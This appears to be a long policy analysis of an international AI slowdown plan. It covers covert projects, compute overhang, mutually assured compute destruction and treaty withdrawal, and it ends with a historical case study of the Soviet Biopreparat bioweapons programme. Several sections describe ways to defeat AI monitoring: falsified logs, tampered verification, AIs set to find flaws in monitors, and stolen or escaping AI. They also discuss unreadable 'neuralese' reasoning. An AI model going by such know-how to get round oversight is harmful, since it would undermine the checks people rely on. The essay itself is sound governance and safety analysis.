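A hidden project can read all the research that the AI Futures Project's plan makes public, including results from experiments it would never have the resources to run, without sharing any of its own.

The plan is based on the claim that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. It therefore improves AI mainly by adding chips and restrains the search for better algorithms. A secret project with a fixed number of chips gains almost nothing when companies train permitted AI on ten times as many chips, but it gains as much as anyone when someone finds a better method.

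They also distinguish discoveries that are easy to copy, such as a new design for an AI model, from those that are not. A huge library of training exercises is hard to reproduce from a paper, as is software fitted closely to particular hardware, and some methods only work at very large scale.

How well this answer works depends on how much the plan can slow algorithmic progress. Suppose published methods double what each chip can do every two years. By 2040, after ten years, the hidden chips are 32 times as useful, which makes up for the 30-fold shortage. The open companies have gained just as much, but the ceiling stops them from using it to build superintelligence. If the doubling takes five years, the hidden chips are only four times as useful by 2040, and the shortage is still more than sevenfold.

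One algorithmic discovery could have the same effect as many small ones. In the launch discussion, a commenter pointed out that 1.5 million H100e can match or exceed the raw computing speed of 1.5 million human brains, if a brain does about a thousand trillion operations a second. On that view, the hidden project already has far more hardware than intelligence requires and lacks only the right algorithm. Another commenter thought researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm good enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, because the plan regulates large computing clusters but not ideas.

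One author replied that sudden improvements of this kind, which work with far less compute than the leading companies use, have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The author would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort on it under the plan.

Alexander hopes that expert-level AIs working on safety will replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind that people can prove things about. That research could easily also produce a more efficient kind of AI. Regulators could try to keep such a result secret, but the plan depends on publishing research.

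Keeping the companies' methods secret would also have drawbacks. A hidden project would then have to steal them, but the Chinese government may well be able to steal at least some. Inspectors would lose their best way to notice dangerous research in the open companies, and could not easily replace it.

### Expert AI for everyone

A second objection is that the hidden project seems to need only the last step, not to build its own AI from scratch, because by the late 2030s AI as good as top human experts is in ordinary use around the world.

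The reply is that these AIs run in guarded data centres, where monitors check what people use them for, so a hidden project would find it very hard to use them for AI research unnoticed. Stealing an AI would also be difficult. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying an AI out over the network would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices.

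This is a good defence against theft by a company or a criminal. It is less certain against the government of the country that hosts the data centre, although foreign auditors would be watching and AIs from other countries would monitor the AIs inside.

Monitoring use is harder, because customers in the scenario are also promised privacy. A monitor has to recognise forbidden AI research among a vast amount of ordinary programming and mathematics, and report it without revealing anyone's business. Some companies are working on tools for such private auditing. If the tools fail, the hidden project's shortage of labour largely disappears, though it is still short of chips for experiments and training. In the square-root model, easing the labour shortage moves the estimate for the project from 30 years towards five or six.

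### When a failed project still pays

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought the chance of a covert project must be much higher than 10%. The reader argued that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing and cheating even if the hidden project failed.

The reader's argument concerns the chance that China tries a secret project, not the 10% chance that such a project succeeds. It gives strong reason to think China would prefer signing to racing from behind. But China gets the slowdown whether or not it cheats, though the slowdown may end if the Americans find the project. With the values from the earlier model, a project with a 10% chance of success is worth 35 to the government running it, compared with 50 for complying.

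The case for a secret project becomes much stronger if discovery comes late or has mild consequences. By the eighth year of an agreement, a government has already received most of the benefit. If getting caught is then worth 48 instead of 30, the secret project is worth about 51, slightly more than complying. So the penalty for cheating has to stay severe until the end of the agreement, even as the government has less to lose.

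A hidden project could also serve as insurance, since the authors give the agreement only about even odds of lasting to 2040 in good shape. A small team that had spent years on forbidden algorithms might know things that no open company knew. If the agreement collapsed, the team's government could use those algorithms on all of its declared chips at once. The project could then be very valuable even if it would never have reached superintelligence alone. The 10% estimate doesn't include this case.

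Another comment on the AI Futures Project's blog describes the plan in a way that allows for all this. America, "knowing China will cheat at the margins and eventually leave", gives up some of its lead so that the world gets several years of safety research. An agreement on those terms can be worth having even if it is unstable, provided it lasts long enough and the cheating stays marginal.

### The same project in a world with few chips

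How much a hidden project matters depends on how much computing power everyone else has. In *AI 2040*, the world keeps building chips and has 60 billion H100e by 2034, as Hamamoto reports. A secret project with 100,000 H100e would have one for every 600,000 elsewhere. Its AI would probably be no better than what anyone could rent, and if it invented something dangerous, its rivals would have millions of expert AIs to help them respond.

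Suppose the countries had instead dismantled most of their chips and chip factories, as some critics of the plan prefer. If a million H100e were left in the world, the same hidden project would have a tenth of that number and might well be the largest AI project anywhere.

One of the scenario's authors described how this could go wrong. It is 2040, the economy has recovered from the loss of its chips, and governments have spent years arguing over how to restart AI development. The hidden project has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times better since 2030. It is far ahead of any open company and a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later.

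Dismantling also makes the project harder to run. Its staff can't read new research if nobody is publishing any, and they can't rent expert AI from a foreign company or easily replace chips that fail. In 2030 the project would also start with fewer chips if inspectors destroyed most of them before its government could divert any. Detection becomes simpler in one respect too, because almost any large AI cluster would be a violation and inspectors would no longer have to separate permitted from forbidden work.

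So dismantling probably makes success less likely but more valuable. If it cut the chance of success from 10% to 3%, cheating would become less attractive as long as the value of success rose to less than about three times its previous level. But a monopoly on advanced AI could be worth far more than three times as much as a slightly better AI in a world where many others have advanced AI.

Some supporters of slowing AI prefer an intermediate plan, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. One supporter thought this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. Under this plan, a covert project would benefit from public algorithms and face weaker competition, but its government would have fewer chips to divert.

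The AI Futures Project has a model meant to cover such cases, but the author who imagined the hidden project of 2040 thought the outcome was not obvious.

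## Open breakout: retaliation, withdrawal and the speed of a resumed race

A government that breaks an agreement openly can use all the chips in its declared data centres, rather than just a few hidden ones. In *AI 2040*, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034. A country with a tenth of them would have 12,000 times as many as the secret project in the story. The government also only has to finish before the other side stops it, rather than stay hidden for a decade.

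The longer the agreement lasts, the faster a resumed race might move. Companies keep building chips while the limits hold, and a government that ignored the limits could turn all of those chips to AI research at once. People who study such agreements call this buildup a *compute overhang*, and it could sharply speed up AI development if the limits ended.

### How a slowdown shortens the next race

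Tom Davidson's July 2026 essay for Forethought compares the chips to dry tinder. In the analogy, people in a city stop a fire outside the gates, then build huge wooden structures to help them study the fire and guide it safely. Those structures would burn in minutes.

His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own figures. The project expects the world's compute to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes it roughly 100 times as large. Growth then slows, but by 2040 compute has grown by roughly another 100 times. The project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so

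speed-up = 5ⁿ, where n is the number of tenfold increases in compute

By 2033 there have been two tenfold increases, and the explosion is 25 times as fast. By 2040 there have been four, and it is 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The factor of five matters a lot here, and Cotra's square-root formula can be used to check it roughly. Under this formula, ten times as many chips make research about 3.2 times as fast if the extra chips are used only for experiments, and ten times as fast if they also run ten times as many AI researchers.

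| Year | Compute compared with 2030 | Length at 3.2x per tenfold increase | Length at 5x | Length at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100x | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 days |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 4 days | 14 hours | 53 minutes |

The bottom row isn't a literal forecast, because some work has to happen in order and more chips don't shorten every step. Suppose the path to superintelligence includes twenty experiments that each depend on the previous one and take at least two days. The explosion would then last at least forty days, whatever the formula gives. AI researchers might find ways to avoid these waits, but to finish in a day they would have to avoid nearly all of them on the first attempt.

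Kokotajlo gives a milder figure in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He says that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month away by 2033, which is still short enough to change the incentives. Bostrom's test for a decisive lead compares the length of the transition with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. *AI 2040* keeps the two countries almost level, but if the transition takes a month, a country can create a decisive gap by starting a month before the other.

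The fear that someone else will start early also grows over time. Davidson points out that more companies and countries acquire enough chips for a fast explosion as the 2030s go on. If ten projects could each start one, and each had a 1% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tried that year would be nearly 10%.

Whether the overhang makes the plan a bad idea depends on what would happen without the plan. Someone who thinks an explosion in 2030 would be 99% likely to kill everyone has almost nothing to lose if a later one is 100 times as fast. Davidson contrasts this person with someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent any explosion in 2030 and puts the risk of extinction at 10%. For the second person, the slowdown could allow the missing compute to build up and so create the danger it was meant to prevent.

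### Methods that everyone knows and nobody may use

Under the plan, knowledge of algorithms accumulates along with chips. Companies may study new algorithms but have to publish what they find. The participating countries, which the scenario calls the Consortium, then decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. After several years there would be a public library of banned methods, described in enough detail for any competent company to try them.

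A government that broke out could immediately start using every banned method. Suppose the Consortium has banned five methods that each double what a chip can do, and their effects multiply. A country that adopted all five would have the equivalent of 32 times as many chips without discovering anything new. Some of the methods would probably be incompatible, and engineers would need time to make the rest work at scale, but the gain could still be large.

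A state that breaks the ban keeps its advantage only while its rivals comply, because they have access to the same research. If a rival government spends two weeks deciding whether the state has really broken the agreement, that state has two weeks alone with the banned methods. A nervous government might therefore act before it has proof.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project wants countries to deliberately adopt what it calls *mutually assured compute destruction* (MACD), in which the United States and China can each disable or destroy the other's data centres. If the agreement collapses, the chips built under it should be disabled or destroyed, so that the new race is no faster than the old one.

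The arrangement would work in two ways. First, American chips would need a regular encrypted message from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Second, each country would build its new data centres within easy reach of the other's army, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Kokotajlo recommends both because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A government might fear that its rival was faking the messages, but soldiers at the gate would be hard to fake. He expects that if Chinese troops came to seize an American data centre in Mongolia, the staff would wreck the chips to keep China from getting them. Either way, the US would lose the chips, perhaps without any deaths. If the same data centre were in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington, which could easily start a world war.

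Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host the data centres. The entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada makes a soft target. Mowshowitz doubts this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the hosts were paid well. Kokotajlo is happy to use other countries, and thinks several would volunteer because having the world's chips on their soil would give them power over those chips. That power is also a complication, because the host too could destroy the chips. He expects hard bargaining over who has the ability to destroy them, and thinks the talks could plausibly fail because of it.

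Destroying data centres alone wouldn't be enough, because a country could replace the chips if it still had its chip factories, and could replace the factories if it still had billions of robots. The plan therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival can also destroy. Davidson concludes that retaliation would in practice mean destroying most of the physical economy.

### Noticing in time

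Suppose the other side needs ten days to notice a violation, confirm it and act. That delay is 3% of an intelligence explosion that lasts a year and about 70% of one that lasts two weeks. If the explosion lasts 14 hours, the response comes more than a week after it ends.

Retaliating partway through a violator's intelligence explosion might still fail. Davidson describes a violator that tampers with the monitoring equipment and starts the explosion in secret. It keeps copying its best AI and new discoveries to other locations, so by the time the other side destroys the data centres, the violator has what it needs to win the race to rebuild them. It also plans to defend its own data centres for as long as possible, and to attack its rival's as soon as the rival finds out.

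The slow connections that Alexander describes would make it hard to copy out an entire AI. They would do much less to protect a discovery, because the description of a better training method might fit in a few pages.

To speed up detection, Kokotajlo proposes that each research data centre publish its activity logs as they are created. Foreign governments, academics and rival companies could then read them, and the rivals would be especially keen to find something wrong. An auditor who visits once a month, by contrast, gives a company a month to misbehave between visits, and may not recognise a dangerous experiment that looks like ordinary safety research.

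This would be very good at catching a company that does something dangerous and logs it honestly. It would be less useful against a government that falsifies the logs, the case that worries Davidson. By the late 2030s, such a government could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring. He suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to do this, but admits the rule would be awkward because the people who strengthen the monitoring also have to look for its flaws. A more optimistic reader of the Forethought essay thought good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems with MACD.

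### Striking in time

Once a government has decided to retaliate, its fastest method is to stop sending the encrypted messages that keep the other country's chips running. How quickly the chips stop depends on how often they need a new message. If they need one every hour, a violator loses the use of its chips within the hour, but a broken cable could also quickly shut down much of the other country's economy. A monthly message removes that risk but gives a violator up to a month to finish its breakout.

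The messages don't help if the violator has secretly disabled the mechanism. The other side then has to use force, and Davidson thinks a well-prepared violator could disrupt its enemy's military operations and fly in troops to hold the data centres. A few days might be enough. He suggests forbidding each country to keep a military presence near its own data centres or near the country that hosts them. American forces would have to stay well away from Mongolia, and Chinese forces well away from Canada.

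Stopping a breakout is harder still when more countries are involved. If European companies catch up, as the plan intends, some of Europe's data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. If Europe then broke out, the United States could destroy only the data centres within its reach and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China might prefer to join Europe, and the two could then carry out an intelligence explosion that the United States was unable to stop.

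### Choosing to strike

The hardest problem, in Davidson's view, is that a government able to retaliate may decide not to.

Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents the act that everyone wants to prevent. The United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would attack it in return. Under MACD, the act to prevent is an intelligence explosion, and the punishment is destroying the violator's data centres. But a country that destroys its rival's data centres will lose its own. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages countries from punishing a violator, which leaves the violator freer to carry on.

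Suppose the United States breaks out and China has to choose. If China retaliates, both countries lose most of their new industry, and the result is worth 15 to China on a scale where the working agreement was worth 50. If China does nothing, it gets 30 as long as the Americans keep control of their AI, and 0 if the AI escapes. With m as the chance of escape, China should retaliate only if

15 > 30(1 − m)

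which means a chance of escape above 50%. If China puts it at 30%, doing nothing is worth 21 and China lets the explosion go ahead.

The threat also weakens as the economy depends more on AI. If retaliation in 2038 would leave China with only 5, retaliation is worthwhile only if China puts the chance of escape above 83%. So the threat might be weakest when the overhang is largest. But China may think that an American victory would mean the end of its government, even if the AI stayed under control. If it values that outcome at 10 instead of 30, in the original example it should retaliate however safe the AI seems.

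Governments would face political pressure to do nothing. Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy. Presidents will also change, and public support for the slowdown may fade. A government that takes even a few days to decide might act too late.

Kokotajlo agrees that the losses from destroying a rival's chips would be enormous, and he thinks they should be. If they were small, governments would threaten to destroy chips over tariffs. He wants the losses to be large enough that a country would accept them only to stop something even worse, such as its own complete loss of power. Countries would respond to lesser offences with the ordinary tools of diplomacy, from trade restrictions to an Olympic boycott.

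When Rodriguez asked what would happen if nobody dared to retaliate, Kokotajlo described a hypothetical case. The agreement has lasted for years and safety research has made real progress. A new American president likes AI, and American companies say they have found a safe way to superintelligence. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies over an unlikely danger, so the United States goes ahead.

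He thinks this is much better than the race he expects without an agreement. The world has had years to learn about AI, and the other governments have held back because the danger seems modest. If they thought the danger was extreme, or that America meant to conquer them, they would retaliate.

This is a good defence of the plan as a way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but a weaker one of the agreement's stability, because in this story a country leaves and gets away with it. The defence also relies on the governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo says his main worry is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous. If they do so in 2038, the overhang will leave them little time to correct the mistake.

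Davidson's remedy is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without human approval. A country that expected an automatic response would have much less reason to bet that its rival wouldn't retaliate. But if the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be almost a 10% chance that it destroyed most of the economy by mistake within a decade. Two governments that disagreed about what counted as a violation would also struggle to agree on what to program.

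### Nothing as clear as a missile

1a3orn argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles and bombers. The Americans know they would see a Russian attack, the Russians know this, and the Americans know that the Russians know it. An intelligence explosion would give no such signal. 1a3orn asks readers to imagine nuclear deterrence if the only warning came when a panel of famously quarrelsome experts agreed that missiles had been launched, or might have been.

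If the signal is vague, a government should expect its rival to miss some real violations. It should also expect the weapon to go off for reasons unrelated to AI. 1a3orn suggests that China, if its economy depended less on AI chips, could decide to cripple everyone's compute and come out ahead. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would use a weapon this quick and bloodless on a whim. Before signing, each government would compare a vague danger from AI with a definite new danger from its main rival.

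Kokotajlo comes closest to answering this in his interview with Rodriguez, where he accepts that it may be unclear how frightening a given activity is. He thinks any attempt to build superintelligence has this problem. The plan gives regulators more time and information, and it lets companies argue against their competitors' methods in public, like opposing lawyers in court. He says anyone who finds this too risky should support shutting down AI development.

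That may be right about the judgement of safety, but a deterrent also needs something that both sides will recognise as a violation. An agreement could partly provide this by choosing signals that don't require any opinion about AI, such as a data centre's operators expelling inspectors, disabling its message system or running a huge job without logging it. These are much easier to recognise than an intelligence explosion, although a broken sensor could look like sabotage. They wouldn't help in the case Kokotajlo describes, where the inspectors are still in the building and the two governments disagree about whether the research is safe.

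### Deterrence without an agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. To keep sabotage from leading to war, they recommend that states settle in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

Mowshowitz describes MACD as a version of MAIM, and the two share a purpose, but MAIM doesn't need a treaty. It relies on AI projects already being fairly easy to sabotage, whereas under MACD countries would make themselves easier to attack. MAIM also allows a small response. If China were alarmed by one project in Texas, it could corrupt that project's software and leave the rest of the American economy alone. The Americans might retaliate, but MAIM doesn't guarantee that China would lose its own data centres.

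That probably makes a MAIM threat easier to believe. It is also less likely to end the danger, since a company can repair its software and try again.

According to the Longterm Wiki, critics of MAIM at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that states may be unable to see what their rivals are doing and may not know which acts would provoke an attack. They also warn that sabotage could escalate, and that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that undermine the comparison. Supporters reply that MAIM describes a situation that already exists, and that states could build cooperation and verification on top of it.

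MACD does better on the first of these concerns because inspectors and public logs let each side see what the other is doing. It also lowers the risk of escalation by moving the targets to a third country. It does no better at defining which acts would trigger an attack, and it makes retaliation far more expensive.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of MAIM, adds a reason for openness that would also help an agreement. Powerful states can deter each other but can't reliably deter terrorists, so each wants the others to keep track of their own best chips, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, it holds that superintelligence would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence to make its owner dominant. If a hurried intelligence explosion couldn't do that, a victim of breakout would have less to fear and could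 reasonably choose not to destroy its own economy by retaliating.

### Leaving one step at a time

MACD works poorly against staged withdrawal, in which a government leaves the agreement through a series of small breaches. Its penalty for a violation is destroying most of two economies, and no government would impose that over a refused inspection.

Suppose China gets 50 from the agreement and would get 15 if it retaliated. The United States takes ten steps, each of which lowers China's payoff by 5. After the first step, China still has 45, so retaliating would leave it worse off. If China considers only its present position, it has no reason to retaliate until the eighth step, when its payoff falls to 10. By then the United States may be so far ahead that retaliation no longer works.

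China would do better to respond to the first step as part of a plan. But it can't be sure there is a plan, because each step will come with an innocent explanation, and some of the explanations will be true. Both governments therefore need smaller punishments that they are willing to use. For example, if one country refuses an inspection, the other could switch off one of the refusing country's data centres for a week. The message system could in principle do this, though the punished country might switch off a data centre in return.

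A formal withdrawal clause creates a different problem. Arms control treaties commonly let a party leave after a few months' notice, and a country that gives notice has broken no rule. Six months' notice is half as long as a one-year explosion and about twelve times as long as a two-week one. If the limits and inspections stay in force until then, the other side has plenty of time to prepare. But when the notice period ends, both countries will have an enormous stock of chips and no limits, and each has good reason to fear that the other will start just before then.

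An agreement could avoid this by requiring that, before the notice period ends, both sides destroy the chips built under the deal. That would fit Kokotajlo's principle that a breakdown should return everyone to where they were before the deal. Leaving lawfully would then mean a very large loss, which would discourage withdrawal but might also encourage a government to leave without notice.

Alexander's examples of decaying deals in *Introducing Plan A* include New START and the Iran nuclear agreement. He says the Iran agreement barely lasted two years. A plan that needs ten years would have to survive several changes of government, any of which could begin a withdrawal.

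### What each side has left after a collapse

The plan lets countries keep some chips in "cold storage", out of each other's reach. These reserves match what each country had before the agreement. In a footnote, Davidson compares the reserves with the chips in use in 2040.

| | United States | China | Everyone else | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | About 2 to 1 |
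| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |

If the agreement collapses and nobody retaliates, China enters the race with more than half as much compute as the United States, but with only a tenth as much if the two countries destroy each other's data centres. *AI 2040* puts the world's compute at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If the reserves were that size, the United States would have 160 million and China 16 million.

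This makes the two threats very unequal. If China breaks out, the United States has a strategic reason to retaliate, because the destruction would restore its old lead. If the United States breaks out and China retaliates, China loses most of its industry and falls further behind. An American president who understood this might doubt that China would ever retaliate, and a Chinese leader might suspect that the United States would welcome an excuse to retaliate.

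Larger reserves for China would make its threat more believable. If the reserves also stood at two to one, retaliation would harm both countries greatly but leave the balance between them unchanged. The United States would then have given up its lead permanently, even if the agreement failed, so Washington would be even less likely to sign.

Davidson also worries about the opposite danger, that the plan could help China win. It gives China nearly as many chips as the United States, along with every published algorithm. If the deal fails and nobody retaliates, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is today, and its factories could add to that advantage. Even after mutual destruction, it would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip designs. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably put the whole world under one dictator, but he believes the plan reduces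 the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of that outcome. Kokotajlo stresses that the United States keeps more compute than China throughout the scenario.

### Limiting chips instead of software

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. *AI 2040* does roughly the reverse by restraining software and letting the world add chips.

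If the agreement broke down, companies under Davidson's version would have no large stock of unused compute. They could start building more, but factories and data centres take a long time to build and are easy to detect. Suppose an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, and slow software progress has since achieved four-fifths of what it would have. The rest would take about ten weeks on the old stock of chips. That is fast, but the other side would have far more time to respond than if it took 14 hours.

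The drawback is that adding chips may be a safer way to improve AI than improving software. Companies with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read and check. If compute were scarce, they would be tempted to use smaller, more efficient models that reason in *neuralese*, streams of numbers that people cannot understand. Davidson considers this a serious disadvantage, but adds that researchers will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe, and could do so with the help of the AIs they can already read.

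Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and says he would be happy with it, but he prefers his own plan for several reasons. Progress in software is harder to reverse than progress in hardware, because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to go wrong than larger versions of familiar ones. Finally, a safe method might need ten times as much compute as a dangerous one. Companies could afford that after a year or two if the world kept building chips, but if it had stopped, the safe method would make their AI ten times as expensive to run.

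A reader of the Forethought essay objected that software is much less predictable, because someone might invent an AI that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. Such an invention would also make more pressing 1a3orn's question about how the two governments would settle disputes over research, which is harder to measure than a stock of chips.

The choice also affects which kind of breakout an agreement can resist. Without an overhang, an open breakout is slow. But because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects, Davidson's version helps secret cheats more. He suggests stronger security, and software that works only at very large scale or runs badly on anything but the companies' own hardware. If these measures failed, the agreement would have reduced the risk of open breakout by increasing the risk of secret cheating, which inspectors might miss.

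Davidson isn't sure which version is safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. His argument for limiting chips first is that changing course would be easier. If researchers found that they couldn't trust AIs that reason in neuralese, governments could allow more data centres, though building them would take time. If the world built the data centres first and then found that nobody would carry out MACD, governments would have to persuade people to demolish some of the most valuable property on Earth.

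Neither he nor anyone else has yet worked through the alternative year by year, as *AI 2040* does for its own plan. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) asks for competing plans in the same detailed form, because a plan that nobody has tried to write out as a story is more likely to contain hidden difficulties.

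## Biopreparat: the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention

Nobody is known to have tried a covert AI project, so estimates of how one would fare are untested. But the Soviet Union ran a covert biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for more than fifteen years under a treaty that banned it. Historians know a good deal about how the programme stayed hidden and how other countries found out about it, but less about why Soviet leaders wanted it.

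### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. They must also destroy any they already have or convert them to peaceful use. The U.S. State Department (2025) judges other countries against these two rules in its report on arms control compliance.

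Violations are hard to recognise because the rules depend on purpose. Two laboratories might grow the same germ in the same equipment, one to test a vaccine and the other to design a weapon, and only the second would break the treaty. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, points out that weapons laboratories have few features visible to a satellite. Being inside the building makes it only slightly easier to tell peaceful from military work.

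The convention doesn't provide for inspectors. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone when President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971. The historian Milton Leitenberg told Congress that when the Americans and Soviets negotiated the final text, they removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft (Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

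A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but Russia can veto an investigation, as the Soviet Union could. Members have since added voluntary measures and annual declarations that are politically but not legally binding. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes verification as still missing.

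### A civilian agency with a military customer

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s it had a large nuclear arsenal, and its military leaders had come to think biological weapons less important. At the end of 1971, however, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. When the Soviet Union signed the convention a few months later, its leaders had already decided to violate it.

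Biopreparat was the civilian part of the expanded programme. According to Smithson, a secret decree launched the programme in 1971 and a second created Biopreparat in 1973. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says the 1971 decree had already ordered its creation. Either way, it was growing before the convention took effect and kept growing afterwards.

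A directorate of the Ministry of Defence funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. To outsiders, it appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology organisation. This was partly true, because many of its sites made medicines and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad.

Few of those staff knew what the whole programme was for. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of secrecy. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs. At the second level, officials told them their work would help defend the country against an aggressive American programme. They learned only at the third level that their work was offensive. One scientist threw up within minutes of learning that the work was for weapons.

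By the end of the 1980s the programme had 40–50 facilities across several ministries and an island test site. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready to begin mass production if the leadership expected a major war. Smithson reports that in 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan to develop the programme further.

The Soviet biological weapons program is usually estimated to have employed about 65,000 people. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts 30,000–40,000 of them in Biopreparat, about 15,000 in the Ministry of Defence's institutes and about 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture. These figures add up to 55,000–65,000, so they match the usual total only if Biopreparat was at the top of its range. Smithson also gives a total of 65,000 but puts Biopreparat's share at roughly 30,000.

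Agreement between two sources on a total is less reassuring if both took it from the same place. Smithson takes these figures partly from the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, and partly from two other works of the 1990s. The figures also don't show how many people worked on weapons and how many made vaccines or did jobs such as cleaning. NTI counts only about 9,000 of Biopreparat's staff as key scientists and engineers, but even the lowest of these figures implies a very large secret program.

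### Why the leadership cheated

Soviet records from the time of the decision remain classified. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn why the leadership had acted. Researchers obtained some Central Committee documents in 2006, but these date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Accounts of the original motives therefore rely heavily on interviews and on what historians know about Soviet politics.

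The best-supported explanation is the ambition of Soviet scientists. For decades the state had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed modern genetics, which left Soviet biology far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov realised that the quickest way to get it was to promise weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee wouldn't pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

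Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. The only source for Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the Central Committee is a defector who heard about it from friends but never read it. Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for their 2012 history of the programme named Ovchinnikov as the man who won political support for it.

He had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme. Smirnov had to defend it against officials who thought that it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. New technology helped him answer the charge that it had achieved little. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the Ministry of Defence, so a determined general could get much of what he wanted. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff wanted the weapons for a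 major war with the United States or China, but has no document stating this.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended KGB briefings that claimed America was cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

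It is much less clear that Soviet leaders believed the United States still had a biological weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known that it had ended, though they may not have told the decision-makers. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons, and officials who wanted a bigger Soviet programme had good reason not to question such claims too closely. According to Leitenberg, Soviet agencies never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating.

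The United States made this worse by encouraging the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ended the offensive programme, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

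The deception ended only months before the Soviet decision to violate the convention, so it could have influenced that decision. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it did not, and the later Central Committee documents never mention it. But the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to his book with Zilinskas, the deception may have led to a great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Both conclusions can be true, because false intelligence could have changed what the programme worked on without being the reason for it.

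Finally, the leaders had little reason to expect exposure. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the program secret among six factors behind the decision. This too is an inference, but it is easy to accept because no inspector had the right to visit and a large civilian industry provided cover. Secrecy also meant that the weapons could not serve as a deterrent, since the Soviet Union denied having them.

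### From suspicion to proof

American and British intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet programme even before the convention took effect, but they couldn't confirm it. One good clue was a 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a town in Soviet Kazakhstan, which reportedly followed a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Soviet health officials kept the outbreak secret, and NTI finds no sign that Western agencies knew about it at the time.

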